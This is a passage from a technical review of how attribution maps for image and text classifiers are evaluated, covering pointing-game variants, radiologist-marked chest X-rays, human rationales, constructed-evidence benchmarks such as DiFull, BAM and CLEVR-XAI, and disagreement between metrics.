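A map can also have several highest points. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, note that SmoothGrad cuts off the largest values to make its pictures clearer, which can leave many pixels tied for the highest value. Maps that give one score to a whole patch also produce ties. Common software returns the first tied pixel it reaches, usually the one nearest the top of the picture, so a good map can be scored as a miss. Choosing a tied pixel at random avoids this bias, as does scoring the map by the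 fraction of tied pixels inside the marked area.

### Scoring more of the map

Several variants use more of the map. Let aᵢ ≥ 0 be the score of pixel i, and let B be the marked box.

Gu and colleagues found that pointing at the centre was surprisingly accurate on ImageNet, so they made the game harder. They keep the highest-scoring pixels until these hold a share p of the map's total, which they call its energy. If S_p is the set of pixels they keep, then:

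hit if every pixel of S_p lies inside B

When p is close to zero, only the highest point remains, so the rule is the same as in the original game. As p grows, more of the map's energy has to fall on the object.

The energy-based pointing game replaces hits and misses with a proportion. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, use this formula:

energy inside the box = Σ_{i in B} aᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢ

A third approach compares areas. If S is the region where the map exceeds some threshold, its overlap with the box, called intersection over union, is:

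IoU = area of (S ∩ B) / area of (S ∪ B)

The variants can disagree about the same map. Suppose a picture has 100 patches and the box covers 20 of them. A map gives one patch in the box a score of 12 and divides 18 equally among the other 19 patches in the box. The 80 patches outside the box get 0.875 each, or 70 in total. The pointing game counts a hit because the highest patch is in the box, although only 30% of the energy is inside. The thresholded version also counts a hit for any p up to 30% and a miss for any larger value. Another map might give each patch in the box 4.5 and a single patch outside it 10. That map has 90% of its energy inside the box, but the pointing game counts a miss because the highest patch is outside.

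The energy-based score also has weaknesses. A uniform map, which gives every patch the same score, gets 20% here because the box covers 20% of the picture. The result also depends on where zero falls on the map's scale. If we subtract 0.875 from every score in the first map, the patches outside the box drop to zero and the energy inside rises from 30% to 100%. The order of the patches doesn't change, so every removal test that uses only the order would give the same result.

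Xuan and colleagues compared nine methods on three networks, using correctly classified pictures with one marked box. The average share of energy inside the box ranged from 57% to 69% on ImageNet and from 35% to 52% on CUB-200, the collection of bird photographs. They did not include a uniform map for comparison. ImageNet objects often take up much of the picture, so larger boxes may explain part of the difference between the two collections.

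Measures of overlap favour maps that cover the whole object. A map that highlights only 8 patches, all inside the 20-patch box, has an IoU of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues tested overlap on ImageNet by drawing the tightest box around the highlighted area and requiring an IoU of 0.5. Their contrastive maps, which had won the pointing game, failed on 57.0% of the pictures, while the plain version failed on 38.7%. They explain that the contrastive maps usually mark only the most distinctive part of an object. A classifier may use only that part, in which case a map that covered the rest of the object would be less faithful.

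### Radiologists' marks on chest X-rays

A heat map could show doctors whether a model focuses on the same areas they do or on irrelevant ones, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues examined how well the maps match doctors' marks. They compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and medical devices.

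The public test set CheXlocalize has 668 X-rays from 500 patients, on which radiologists outlined the findings. Other radiologists also marked the images, which provides a human score for comparison. This comparison is useful because specialists draw different outlines, so no method can be expected to match them perfectly.

All seven methods did consistently worse than the radiologists, Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma diagnosis that reviews this work, reports that Grad-CAM did best of the seven. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings with complex shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would produce such a gap even if the network had used exactly the right tissue.

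Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident. This may be because a model with low confidence has not detected the finding, so there is little for the map to locate. In that case, the score partly measures how good the classifier is.

A newer study makes it possible to separate the map from the model to some extent. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, built a classifier that divides an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately with the same network and averages the results. If zᵢ is the score of patch i for some finding, the score for the whole image is:

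Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₆₄) / 64

The patches do not interact, so the map of the zᵢ shows exactly how much each patch contributed. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. On CheXlocalize, the classifier's maps had a mean hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network.

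The higher hit rate may simply reflect that the patch-based network used the marked areas more often, since the two sets of maps explain different networks. Wienholt and colleagues instead present it as an improvement in interpretability. At a hit rate of 0.485, the patch-based network's maps still missed the radiologists' outlines about half the time, even though they follow directly from how the network computes its answer. Some of these misses may be due to the size of the patches, since a patch can overlap a finding while the chosen pixel lies outside it, or to cases the model failed to recognise. In the rest, the strongest evidence for the model's answer would have come from outside the outlines, and the map would be accurate.

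### Agreement with human rationales in text

Text classifiers have an equivalent test, in which annotators highlight the words that justify a label and the experimenter compares these words with the ones that score highest in the map. In *ERASER*, DeYoung and colleagues combine precision, the share of selected words that the annotators also highlighted, with recall, the share of highlighted words that the map selected:

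F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the annotators highlight eight words of a film review and the map selects five, four of which are among the eight. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. *ERASER* also includes a version of F1 that compares whole phrases and counts a match when their IoU is at least 0.5. For methods that score every word, it summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs, so the experimenter does not have to choose how many words to select.

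Annotators may stop once they have highlighted enough to justify the label. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "clumsy" and the annotator marks only "dull", a map that selects "clumsy" loses precision, although a person would accept that word as evidence. Low agreement with annotators can therefore understate even how plausible a map is.

DeYoung and colleagues report agreement separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the results can differ. On film reviews, LIME did better than attention on both removal measures, but attention agreed better with the words people had highlighted. Attention would have looked like the better method if only agreement had been reported, even though it was worse at finding the words the model needed.

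### When a miss is correct

The main objection to all these tests is that they assume the classifier uses the object. When it does not, as with the snow-reliant classifier, a faithful map counts as a miss. The tests are therefore misleading for the models whose flaws people most need explanations to expose.

Such models exist in medicine. Wienholt and colleagues cite work by Zech and colleagues on a network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the "L" or "R" labels that mark the patient's left and right sides. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied on such labels and on the image borders. A map that outlined the lung would have scored well for these networks but misled the doctor. Wienholt and colleagues themselves accept that a map that marks the right tissue is a poor explanation if the model relied on something else.

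The original study has milder examples. The map for "sink" pointed to a faucet, and the map for "skis" pointed to ski poles. Zhang and colleagues list these as typical failures and explain that the objects often appear together. But a network that learned only from labels had no reason to separate a sink from its faucet, so the map may have correctly shown what the network used. Elsewhere in the paper, a map for "father" concentrates on a child, and they conclude that the network associates fathers with children. The cases are alike, but they count only the sink and ski maps as failures.

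Unfaithful maps can also do well. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on the VGG16 network, Guided Backpropagation located objects better than LRP when only the highest point counted. Covering a small square at that point with average colours also lowered the class's output more, by 0.448 compared with 0.371 for LRP and 0.081 for a random position. Yet Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. Much of its success must come from the picture, where a prominent object is easy to outline and likely to matter to any classifier.

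Sagemüller and Verdier agree that the misses may be the most informative cases, since they can reveal a classifier that relies on the background. They still defend a limited use of the test. They argue that if several existing methods score highly, the classifier must rely significantly on the objects, so a new method should be able to find them too.

This reply is sound when the high scores could only have come through the classifier. Scores on pictures with one large object in the middle don't meet that condition, because the centre control also does well on them. Difficult pictures are a better test if the experimenter asks about each object in turn. The photograph alone does not show whether the question is about the dog or the cat, so a method that regularly finds the right one must be getting that information from the network, unless it was trained on the marked boxes. The game normally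 excludes such methods. The methods that agree should also work differently from one another, since five versions of the gradient may share the same errors.

Grad-CAM scored 80.4% on the difficult VOC07 cases, against 41.9% for the centre, which meets most of these conditions. Together with similar scores for RISE, which hides parts of the picture, this is good evidence that the classifier mostly uses the objects in that collection. On the difficult COCO cases, Grad-CAM scored 49.2%, against 15.4% for the centre. The network clearly uses many of the objects, but about half of the maps miss, and the test cannot show how many of those misses are errors. The same question arises for Sagemüller and Verdier's own method, which scored 49.3% on all the COCO cases, against 57.1% for Grad-CAM. They suggest that the extra misses might be a deficiency of the method or might reflect greater sensitivity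 to unusual behaviour in the classifier.

The reply fails for chest X-rays because the scores are low and researchers have already found similar networks using shortcuts. It also applies only to averages. A classifier may use the object in nine pictures out of ten and the background in the tenth. A method that always outlines the object will then score higher than one that correctly shows what the classifier used in all ten. To find out whether a particular miss is an error, the experimenter has to test the model, for example by covering the "L" on the X-ray and checking whether the score for pneumonia falls.

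## Tests in which the important region is known by construction

Covering the "L" on an X-ray shows whether a network used that marker, but the experimenter has to suspect the marker first. Experimenters can instead build the images, labels or network so that they know in advance where the evidence is. A map that points elsewhere is then wrong about the model, regardless of what an annotator would have marked, so the pointing game tests the map's faithfulness to the model. The test's reliability depends on how sure we can be that the model used the intended region.

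### Joining photographs into a grid

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced a type of network called CoDA-Net, whose output is an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. To compare these contributions with ordinary attribution maps, they joined nine pictures of different classes into a 3-by-3 grid and computed a map for each class. The grid pointing game then asks how much of the map stays in the right cell. If A⁺(p) is the score of pixel p, with negative scores set to zero, then:

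localisation score = Σ_{p in the class's cell} A⁺(p) / Σ_{p in the whole grid} A⁺(p)

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 1/9. The test needs no marked objects. Any evidence inside the cell counts, so a map loses no points for highlighting the water around a ship, which the ordinary pointing game would count as a miss.

The design assumes that the evidence for each class lies only in its own cell. To make this more likely, Böhle and colleagues used the images that the network classified most confidently, 500 from CIFAR-10 and 250 from Tiny ImageNet. On both datasets, the CoDA-Net's own contributions scored higher than every ordinary attribution method applied to the same network.

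However, the assumption can fail even when the network is highly confident about each picture. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid that includes two breeds of dog. The network recognised each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, features of one dog affected the score for the other's breed. A faithful map would highlight both dogs, which would lower its score in the test.

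### Cutting the connections between cells

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network so that some cells cannot affect the output. In their setting, DiFull (short for "fully disconnected"), they do the following:

1. Pass the four pictures of a 2-by-2 grid through the convolutional layers separately, so that no picture's features contain anything from another picture.
2. Put the resulting feature grids side by side.
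3. Give each cell its own classification output, computed only from that cell's features.
4. Compute a map of the whole grid for one cell's output, and measure the share of positive scores inside that cell.

Changing a pixel in any of the other three cells leaves this output exactly the same, so any score there is an error. This follows from the network's arithmetic, regardless of what the network has learned. The test also puts pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, so a method that highlights everything resembling the class will mark both, although only one can affect this output.

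The experiment used two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, with ImageNet pictures that they classified with at least 99% confidence. Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods had nearly perfect scores, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE did poorly because each of its random masks reveals pixels from several cells, and RISE attributes the resulting score to all of them.

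Grad-CAM incorrectly highlighted both pictures of the repeated class. To see why, suppose each cell has a single position, and one channel has an activation of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the others. The gradient of the top-left output is 1 in its own cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all four positions, which gives 0.25, and multiplies the whole channel by this average. Both matching cells receive 1, so the localisation score is 0.5. Multiplying activation by gradient at each position instead gives 4 in the top-left cell and 0 in the bottom-right, for a score of 1.

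This error is real, but it need not occur in an ordinary network. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds a plain average over all positions, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM's failure therefore matters mainly for networks that treat positions differently.

Passing the test proves little, since even random scores would pass if they stayed inside the right cell. In an extended version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), Rao and colleagues call a high DiFull score necessary but not sufficient for a good method. They add that a failure could matter in practice when a model has learned to look at one fixed part of the picture. They also show that a good score for LRP can depend on how the network is written down. Two networks that compute the same function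 can get different LRP maps, and someone could construct one in which pixels with no influence get high scores.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually scores higher than Integrated Gradients in the grid pointing game, but it normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the whole network, from the input pixels to the output.

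To compare the methods fairly, Rao and colleagues applied each one at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. For the inner layers, they treated everything before the layer as fixed preprocessing. At the input, Integrated Gradients put positive scores outside the correct cell almost as often as inside it, and Grad-CAM also did very poorly. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well as Grad-CAM. Most of Grad-CAM's usual lead therefore comes from the layer rather than the method's formula. The same pattern appeared on all seven convolutional networks in the extended study.

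Blurring the maps had a similar effect. After smoothing with a Gaussian filter 257 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients maps at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM maps at the last layer on VGG11. That filter was wider than a grid cell, which is 224 pixels across. The grid score tests only whether attribution falls in the right cell, so a method can do well without locating anything within the picture in that cell. For gradient times input, smoothing helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations between layers and can flip the sign of contributions. When they added it to VGG11, smoothing stopped helping there too.

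LRP had the best scores at every layer in the extended study, but only when γ, the parameter that controls how much extra weight it gives to positive contributions as it works backwards, was high. With γ at 0.01 or below, the maps located the right cell poorly. Rao and colleagues explain that suppressing negative contributions carries the signs at the last layer, which are already well localised, down to the pixels. This suppression also means that the best maps in the test leave out part of what the network computes.

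### Pasting objects into scenes

Researchers can also know where the evidence lies by placing it in the image themselves. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks at random places in photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. The resulting dataset, BAM, has 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim trained two ResNet-50 networks on the same pictures, one to classify the object and the other the scene.

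They then checked that each network used the intended part by removing the other. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so each network depends on its own part of the picture and can do without the other. The distribution shift caused by grey backgrounds can hardly explain the drop to 9.8%, because the object classifier still classified the same pictures accurately.

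Yang and Kim claim only that the dog matters more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, not that they know its absolute importance. Their model contrast score is the average score of the object's pixels in the object classifier's map minus their average in the scene classifier's map. Grad-CAM had the largest contrast of the pixel methods. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed from one network to the other, which agrees with its failure when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights.

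A second measure, the input dependence rate, uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of pictures in which a region gets a lower score when a dog covers it than when the original scene is visible, and random regions get about 50%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best. Grad-CAM also did well on the contrast score, but the gradient had one of the weaker contrast scores. Even a faithful method could score below 100%, because a dog pasted over a blank wall covers nothing that the network used.

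For the third measure, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's outputs, and reasoned that the region's score should not change by more than 10% either. In over 80% of pictures, each method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored the dog much higher than the scene it covered. Yang and Kim count this as a false alarm, but the network may have used the dog even though its outputs barely changed. If the covered scene contributed 0.3, and the dog contributes 0.5 from its ears and −0.2 from its tail, the total is the same. A map that keeps only positive scores, as theirs did, would correctly show 0.5 for the dog.

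They also varied how strongly the dog indicated a class. When it appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When it appeared in all ten scenes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. The loss shrank abruptly between these extremes, from 14 to 21 points when the dog appeared in six or fewer scenes to almost nothing when it appeared in seven or more. The experiment supports a distinction between "useful" and "useless" dogs, but not a finer scale for grading the maps.

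### Making the planted feature necessary

A network may not need a planted feature even when the feature predicts the label perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection against BAM, where a scene classifier could recognise the bamboo and ignore the dog. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 78% without the dog, so it made some use of the dog but could still classify most of the pictures without it. The paper also re-examines a later experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which each background always appeared with the same animal, either dogs or birds. A network trained on those pictures was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both, so the claim that a correct map must show only the background was unfounded.

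Their remedy is to spoil the original evidence. They take photographs of two similar bird species, keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Then they add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every picture whose new label is positive. Without the artefact, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the labels are random and the bird gives no information about them. A network that reaches 95% accuracy on the test pictures must have used the artefact, because the chance of reaching that accuracy by guessing is negligible. The region known to be important is the whole area where an artefact may appear, in pictures of both classes. For example, if only positive pictures carry a watermark, an empty corner is evidence for the negative class, so a map that highlights it is correct.

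Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with five kinds of artefact: blur, changes of brightness or hue, pixel noise and a watermark. In the 70% of runs with accuracy above 95%, they measured the share of each map's absolute scores that fell inside the altered region. This share should be close to 100% whatever the region's size, while a random map's share would match the fraction of the picture that the region covers. None of the five attribution methods was consistently close to 100%. The best, SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value, put 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. Maps tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

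SHAP also did better with larger, more visible watermarks, although people most need maps to reveal artefacts they would overlook. The share of attribution inside the region should have risen during training as a network came to rely on the artefact, but it rose clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.

The expected 100% may be too strict for some artefacts. A network can detect that a patch is too bright by comparing it with its surroundings, so some attribution to pixels outside the patch may be correct. This objection is weaker for a watermark, which is recognisable by itself.

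When r is above 0.5, the bird becomes useful again, and the credit has to be divided. Zhou and colleagues do this with the Shapley value of accuracy. Consider a perfect classifier whose accuracy is 50% with neither source of evidence, 100% with the artefact and at most r with the bird alone. Averaged over the two orders in which the sources can be added, the artefact contributes at least

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)]

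The total gain is 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 70% when r is 0.8. Many maps assigned it less than that. This shortfall is weaker evidence against them than the result for r = 0.5, because a map that explains a single prediction doesn't have to divide credit the way a rule for average accuracy does.

The same procedure works for text. Researchers randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which is possible only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

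In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label. They made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation over eleven runs was 25.7 points. In one run, nearly all the attention went to these articles, and a researcher who had trained only that network would have concluded that attention identifies the important words. The layer below the attention combines each word with its neighbours, so the network can use an article while attending to the word next to it. In that case, the attention weights correctly describe a step of the computation but do not show which words mattered.

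### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, rendered 10,000 pictures of three to ten coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. A trained network answers questions about the pictures, and each question determines which region the map should highlight. For a typical question, "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the map should highlight that sphere. The program that generates each picture also records the outline of every shape, so nobody has to mark the regions by hand. The test doesn't alter the network or the pictures, so distribution shift is not a problem.

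There are 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that involve counting or comparison. Arras and colleagues score the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the energy-based pointing game with the object's outline in place of a box. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. If an object covers 500 pixels and 400 of the top 500 fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.8.

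The argument that the network uses the right object depends on how the scenes are designed. The background is uniform, the objects are in random places, and the object that matters changes with the question, so the network cannot use the centre of the picture as a shortcut. It may still use other objects legitimately. To find the *tiny* sphere, for example, a network may have to compare it with a large one, and a map that highlights both would score lower. Shadows on the grey surface may also help to reveal a shape.

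Because the relevant objects in a complex question can't be defined in a unique way, Arras and colleagues provide several outlines, ranging from only the few objects the question is about to every object selected at any step of the reasoning. They also outline all the objects in the scene, as a weaker check that the map avoids the empty background. A map that highlights the background is much harder to justify than one that includes a neighbouring shape.

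They compared ten attribution methods and found that some results contradicted earlier comparisons. They tried ten ways of combining the scores for red, green and blue, and several settings for some methods, then reported the best result for each method, so these are best-case results. Someone explaining an ordinary network can't choose settings this way because they have no outlines of the important region.

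### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a collection of computer-generated birds whose species differ in beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The experimenter can render the same bird again without its beak, which leaves no grey patch, and the training pictures include birds with missing parts. Instead of guessing which parts a network uses, the experimenter removes each one and measures how far the class score falls. A good map should rank the parts by the size of that fall.

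The location of each part is known by construction, but its importance is measured on the trained network. The test therefore still works if the network learns something unexpected, such as recognising a species by its feet alone. However, like other single deletions, the measurement misses parts that can substitute for each other.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) built a text counterpart of the image grid in *Evaluating Neural Network Explanation Methods Using Hybrid Documents and Morphosyntactic Agreement*. They split documents such as newsgroup posts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined ones from different documents into new documents. If a classifier assigns such a hybrid to "hockey", the highest-scoring word in the map should come from a hockey post, which can be checked without an annotator deciding which words are about hockey.

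LRP, DeepLIFT and LIMSSE, an adaptation of LIME to text introduced in the same paper, did best across this test and a grammar test. In the grammar test, a network predicts whether a verb is singular or plural, and the map should point to the verb's subject. The hybrid test has the same weakness as the grid with two dogs, because a post about cars may mention a team or a score, and the classifier may have used that word. A miss is therefore not always the method's error, but a method that misses much more often than others on the same classifier is probably flawed.

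### From artificial pictures to natural ones

Yang and Kim acknowledge that success on BAM does not guarantee correct maps of real photographs. They argue that the test is still useful because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This argument is plausible for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely respond to the network in several experiments. It is less convincing for Grad-CAM in DiFull, where the failure depends on separate outputs that ordinary classifiers don't have.

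Hesse and colleagues found that the best baseline image for Integrated Gradients differed between FunnyBirds and ImageNet, where random values beat zeros on their in-domain single-deletion score. A developer who had chosen the baseline on synthetic birds would therefore have chosen the wrong one for photographs. The best baseline may differ partly because the method gives no credit to a pixel that already has the baseline's colour, and rendered birds and photographs contain different colours.

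Planting the evidence in the data that the real model will use brings the test closer to real use. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before interpreting a model, developers train others that are certain to rely on a known feature and check that the chosen attribution method finds it. For the X-ray classifier, this would mean shuffling the diagnoses, stamping a small mark on the images now labelled positive, training a model on them and checking whether its maps highlight the mark. If they don't, the absence of the "L" from the real model's maps is no reassurance that the model ignores it. If they do, the method can reveal a mark of that size and visibility, but it may still miss a faint difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners.

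## Where the tests agree, where they disagree and how to combine them

Suppose every picture in a collection shows either a cow or a camel, in equal numbers, and the label always names the animal. The background is grass or sand, and it matches the label in 95% of the pictures, with cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier trained on this collection has learned to read only the background, so it is right 95% of the time. One attribution method highlights the background in every picture, and another highlights the animal. For a cow in a field, they produce a grass map and a cow map. Suppose also that the experimenter can remove either part without leaving an outline that reveals the class. The tests then give these results:

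| Test | Grass map | Cow map | Preferred map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, original classifier (lower is better) | 50% | 95% | Grass |
| ROAR (lower is better) | 100% | 95% | Cow |
| KAR (higher is better) | 95% | 100% | Cow |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit | Cow |

The original classifier's accuracy drops to chance when the background is removed but doesn't change when the animal is removed. A new network trained without backgrounds has to learn to recognize the animals and reaches 100% accuracy, while one trained without animals reaches 95%.

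All four results are correct, but they measure different things. The removal test shows that this classifier depends on the grass. ROAR and KAR show that the animal predicts the label better than the background does, which is a fact about the pictures. The pointing game shows that people would mark the cow. A developer who wants to know why the classifier calls a cow on a beach a camel needs the grass map, and a majority vote among the tests would mislead them. The four tests also aren't independent, because keeping only the grass and removing the cow produce the same training pictures.

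Removal and retraining conflict here only because the classifier ignores the animal, the feature that best predicts the label. If it had used the animal, all four tests would rank the cow map higher. If the background had matched the label every time and the animal only 95% of the time, ROAR and KAR would have agreed with the removal test, and only the pointing game would have ranked the cow map higher. The conflict also requires that the new network be able to learn the feature the old one ignored. If its design could not distinguish the animals, removing the background would reduce its accuracy to chance too, and ROAR would rank the grass map higher.

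Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, call the two targets model-centric and data-centric attribution. They note that a model can often make its predictions from only some of the informative features. They left ROAR out of their comparison of tests because it can assess only data-centric attribution.

### Many tests on the same maps

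The cow example explains why tests of different things disagree, but tests that are all supposed to measure faithfulness to the trained model also disagree. Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 measures, 11 of which replace parts of the picture, to a large set of attribution methods on eight image datasets. Correlations between the scores suggested that the measures capture different properties of a map, which is consistent with a smaller 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues. Results also varied considerably between datasets, even for Adebayo and colleagues' test with scrambled weights.

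Some of this disagreement comes from the design of the measures. In their deletion tests, Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels, to keep the pictures close to the training data. The MoRF version therefore checks only the top of the ranking, and the LeRF version only the bottom. A map that correctly puts the beak first but orders everything else badly would do well on MoRF and poorly on LeRF. A third measure, Sensitivity-n, covers the whole ranking by removing random sets of n pixels and correlating the change in output with the sum of their scores.

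Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, kept to removal tests and varied the setting. They ranked eight attribution methods in 26 cases, each combining a dataset, a convolutional network and an order of removal (MoRF or LeRF). For nine pairs of dataset and network, they computed the Spearman correlation between rankings and called it strong if it was above 0.8:

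| What changed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided Backpropagation, for example, did well with a VGG-19 on ImageNet but came third from last with the same type of network on Food 101. The rankings hardly changed between later stages of the same network's training. ROAD, which was designed to make rankings more consistent, produced no strong correlations in the four cases where Duan and colleagues tried it.

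A threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method moves four places and the other seven keep their order, the correlation falls to 0.76. Two rankings can therefore agree about most pairs of methods and still miss the threshold. Even so, the results rule out choosing a method for one network from a ranking published for another.

Duan and colleagues' own remedy is to combine all 26 rankings. If P is the share of cases in which method p beats method q, they look for scores κ that satisfy, for every pair of methods:

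κ_p − κ_q = log( P / (1 − P) )

Gradient times input had the highest combined score, 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. Deconvolution was last with −3.97. With natural logarithms, the gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to gradient times input winning about 56% of the cases, so they are nearly tied. The combined score is a reasonable summary of the 26 cases, but someone working with one network needs the result for that network. On a ResNet-50, for example, gradient times input was far behind Integrated Gradients on Hesse and colleagues' in-domain single-deletion score.

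A change to a method can also improve its score on one test but not another. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, changed the masks in RISE from squares to irregular polygons. Insertion and deletion scores improved slightly in every configuration on ImageNet, but the pointing game score improved only when the masks hid large areas.

### When a picture has a billion pixels

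Most of these tests were designed for pictures about 224 pixels wide, and their usual settings fail on much larger ones. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) explain classifiers that look for tumours in scanned lymph node slides, some of which contain more than five billion pixels. Their method, WaFR, hides large regions first and then searches within the ones that change the output most. They used removal and localisation tests to compare it with twelve other methods that work by altering the input, and had to amend both kinds of test.

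The usual deletion test removes 1% of the pixels at each step. In a picture 8,192 pixels wide and high, that is about 671,000 pixels, while a target of 16 by 16 pixels has only 256. The first step removes the whole target whether a map ranks it first or behind 600,000 background pixels, so both maps get the same score. Danese and colleagues therefore space the steps logarithmically, starting with a fraction of 2⁻¹⁸ of the picture, which is 256 pixels in this example, and measure the area under the curve on the logarithmic scale. If the model's output stays at 1 until the whole target is gone and then drops to 0, the map that ranks the target first scores close to 0 and the other about 0.62, where lower is better.

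For the pointing game, they dropped the 15-pixel margin around the marked object, which rewards coarse maps that only come close to the object. The margin's relative size also varies, from 6.7% of the width of a small picture to 0.2% of the width of one 8,192 pixels wide. They also broke ties at random, because a uniform map would get a perfect score if any tied pixel on the target counted as a hit.

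Even with these changes, the tests gave conflicting results for the same maps. The table shows some of the results for VisA, a collection of photographs of defective products. AUROC here is the probability that a random pixel on the defect ranks above a random pixel from the area around it. Sobol and h-Shap are two of the twelve other methods.

| Map | AUROC (higher is better) | Energy inside the box (higher is better) | Logarithmic deletion (lower is better) |
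|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.019 | 0.956 |
| Centre of the picture | 0.688 | 0.034 | 0.986 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.897 |
| h-Shap | 0.652 | 0.429 | 0.866 |
| Sobol | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.736 |
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 | 0.766 |

A different method scores best in each column. RISE ranks the defect well above its surroundings but has barely more energy inside the box than a random map, because it gives nearly every pixel a positive score and most of the total therefore falls outside a small defect, even when the defect ranks highest. When Danese and colleagues kept only the top 0.1% of pixels in each map, RISE's energy inside the box rose from 0.021 to 0.585, and WaFR's was 0.658. h-Shap, by contrast, has far more energy in the box than RISE, but its AUROC is lower than that of a blob in the centre.

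Such a large change from one processing step supports the warning in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) that results depend heavily on how experimenters process the maps and which model output they explain. Experimenters should make both choices before seeing the scores and keep them the same for every method in a comparison.

Removing WaFR's search step affected two localisation scores very differently. On ten slides with tumours, AUROC fell by only 0.009, but the pointing-game score fell from 1.000 to 0.600. AUROC averages over many patches of the slide, whereas the pointing game depends on the highest-scoring one. The pointing-game result matters more to a pathologist who will look first at the brightest spot.

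On ordinary ImageNet pictures with a VGG16, the random control map had a deletion score of 0.090, better than eleven of the thirteen methods. All thirteen easily beat it on insertion. The likely reason is again that the random map's top-ranked pixels are scattered. Without this control, readers could not tell from the deletion scores that most methods did worse than chance.

Scale can also change how removal works. The slide classifier first discards patches that contain too little tissue, a step most users would regard as routine data preparation. WaFR replaces a hidden patch with an average colour, which usually looks like a patch without tissue, so the classifier discards it instead of processing the replacement. When Danese and colleagues forced the classifier to keep these patches, WaFR's maps hardly changed, but occlusion's maps changed so much that on one slide the correlation with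 the original was −0.59.

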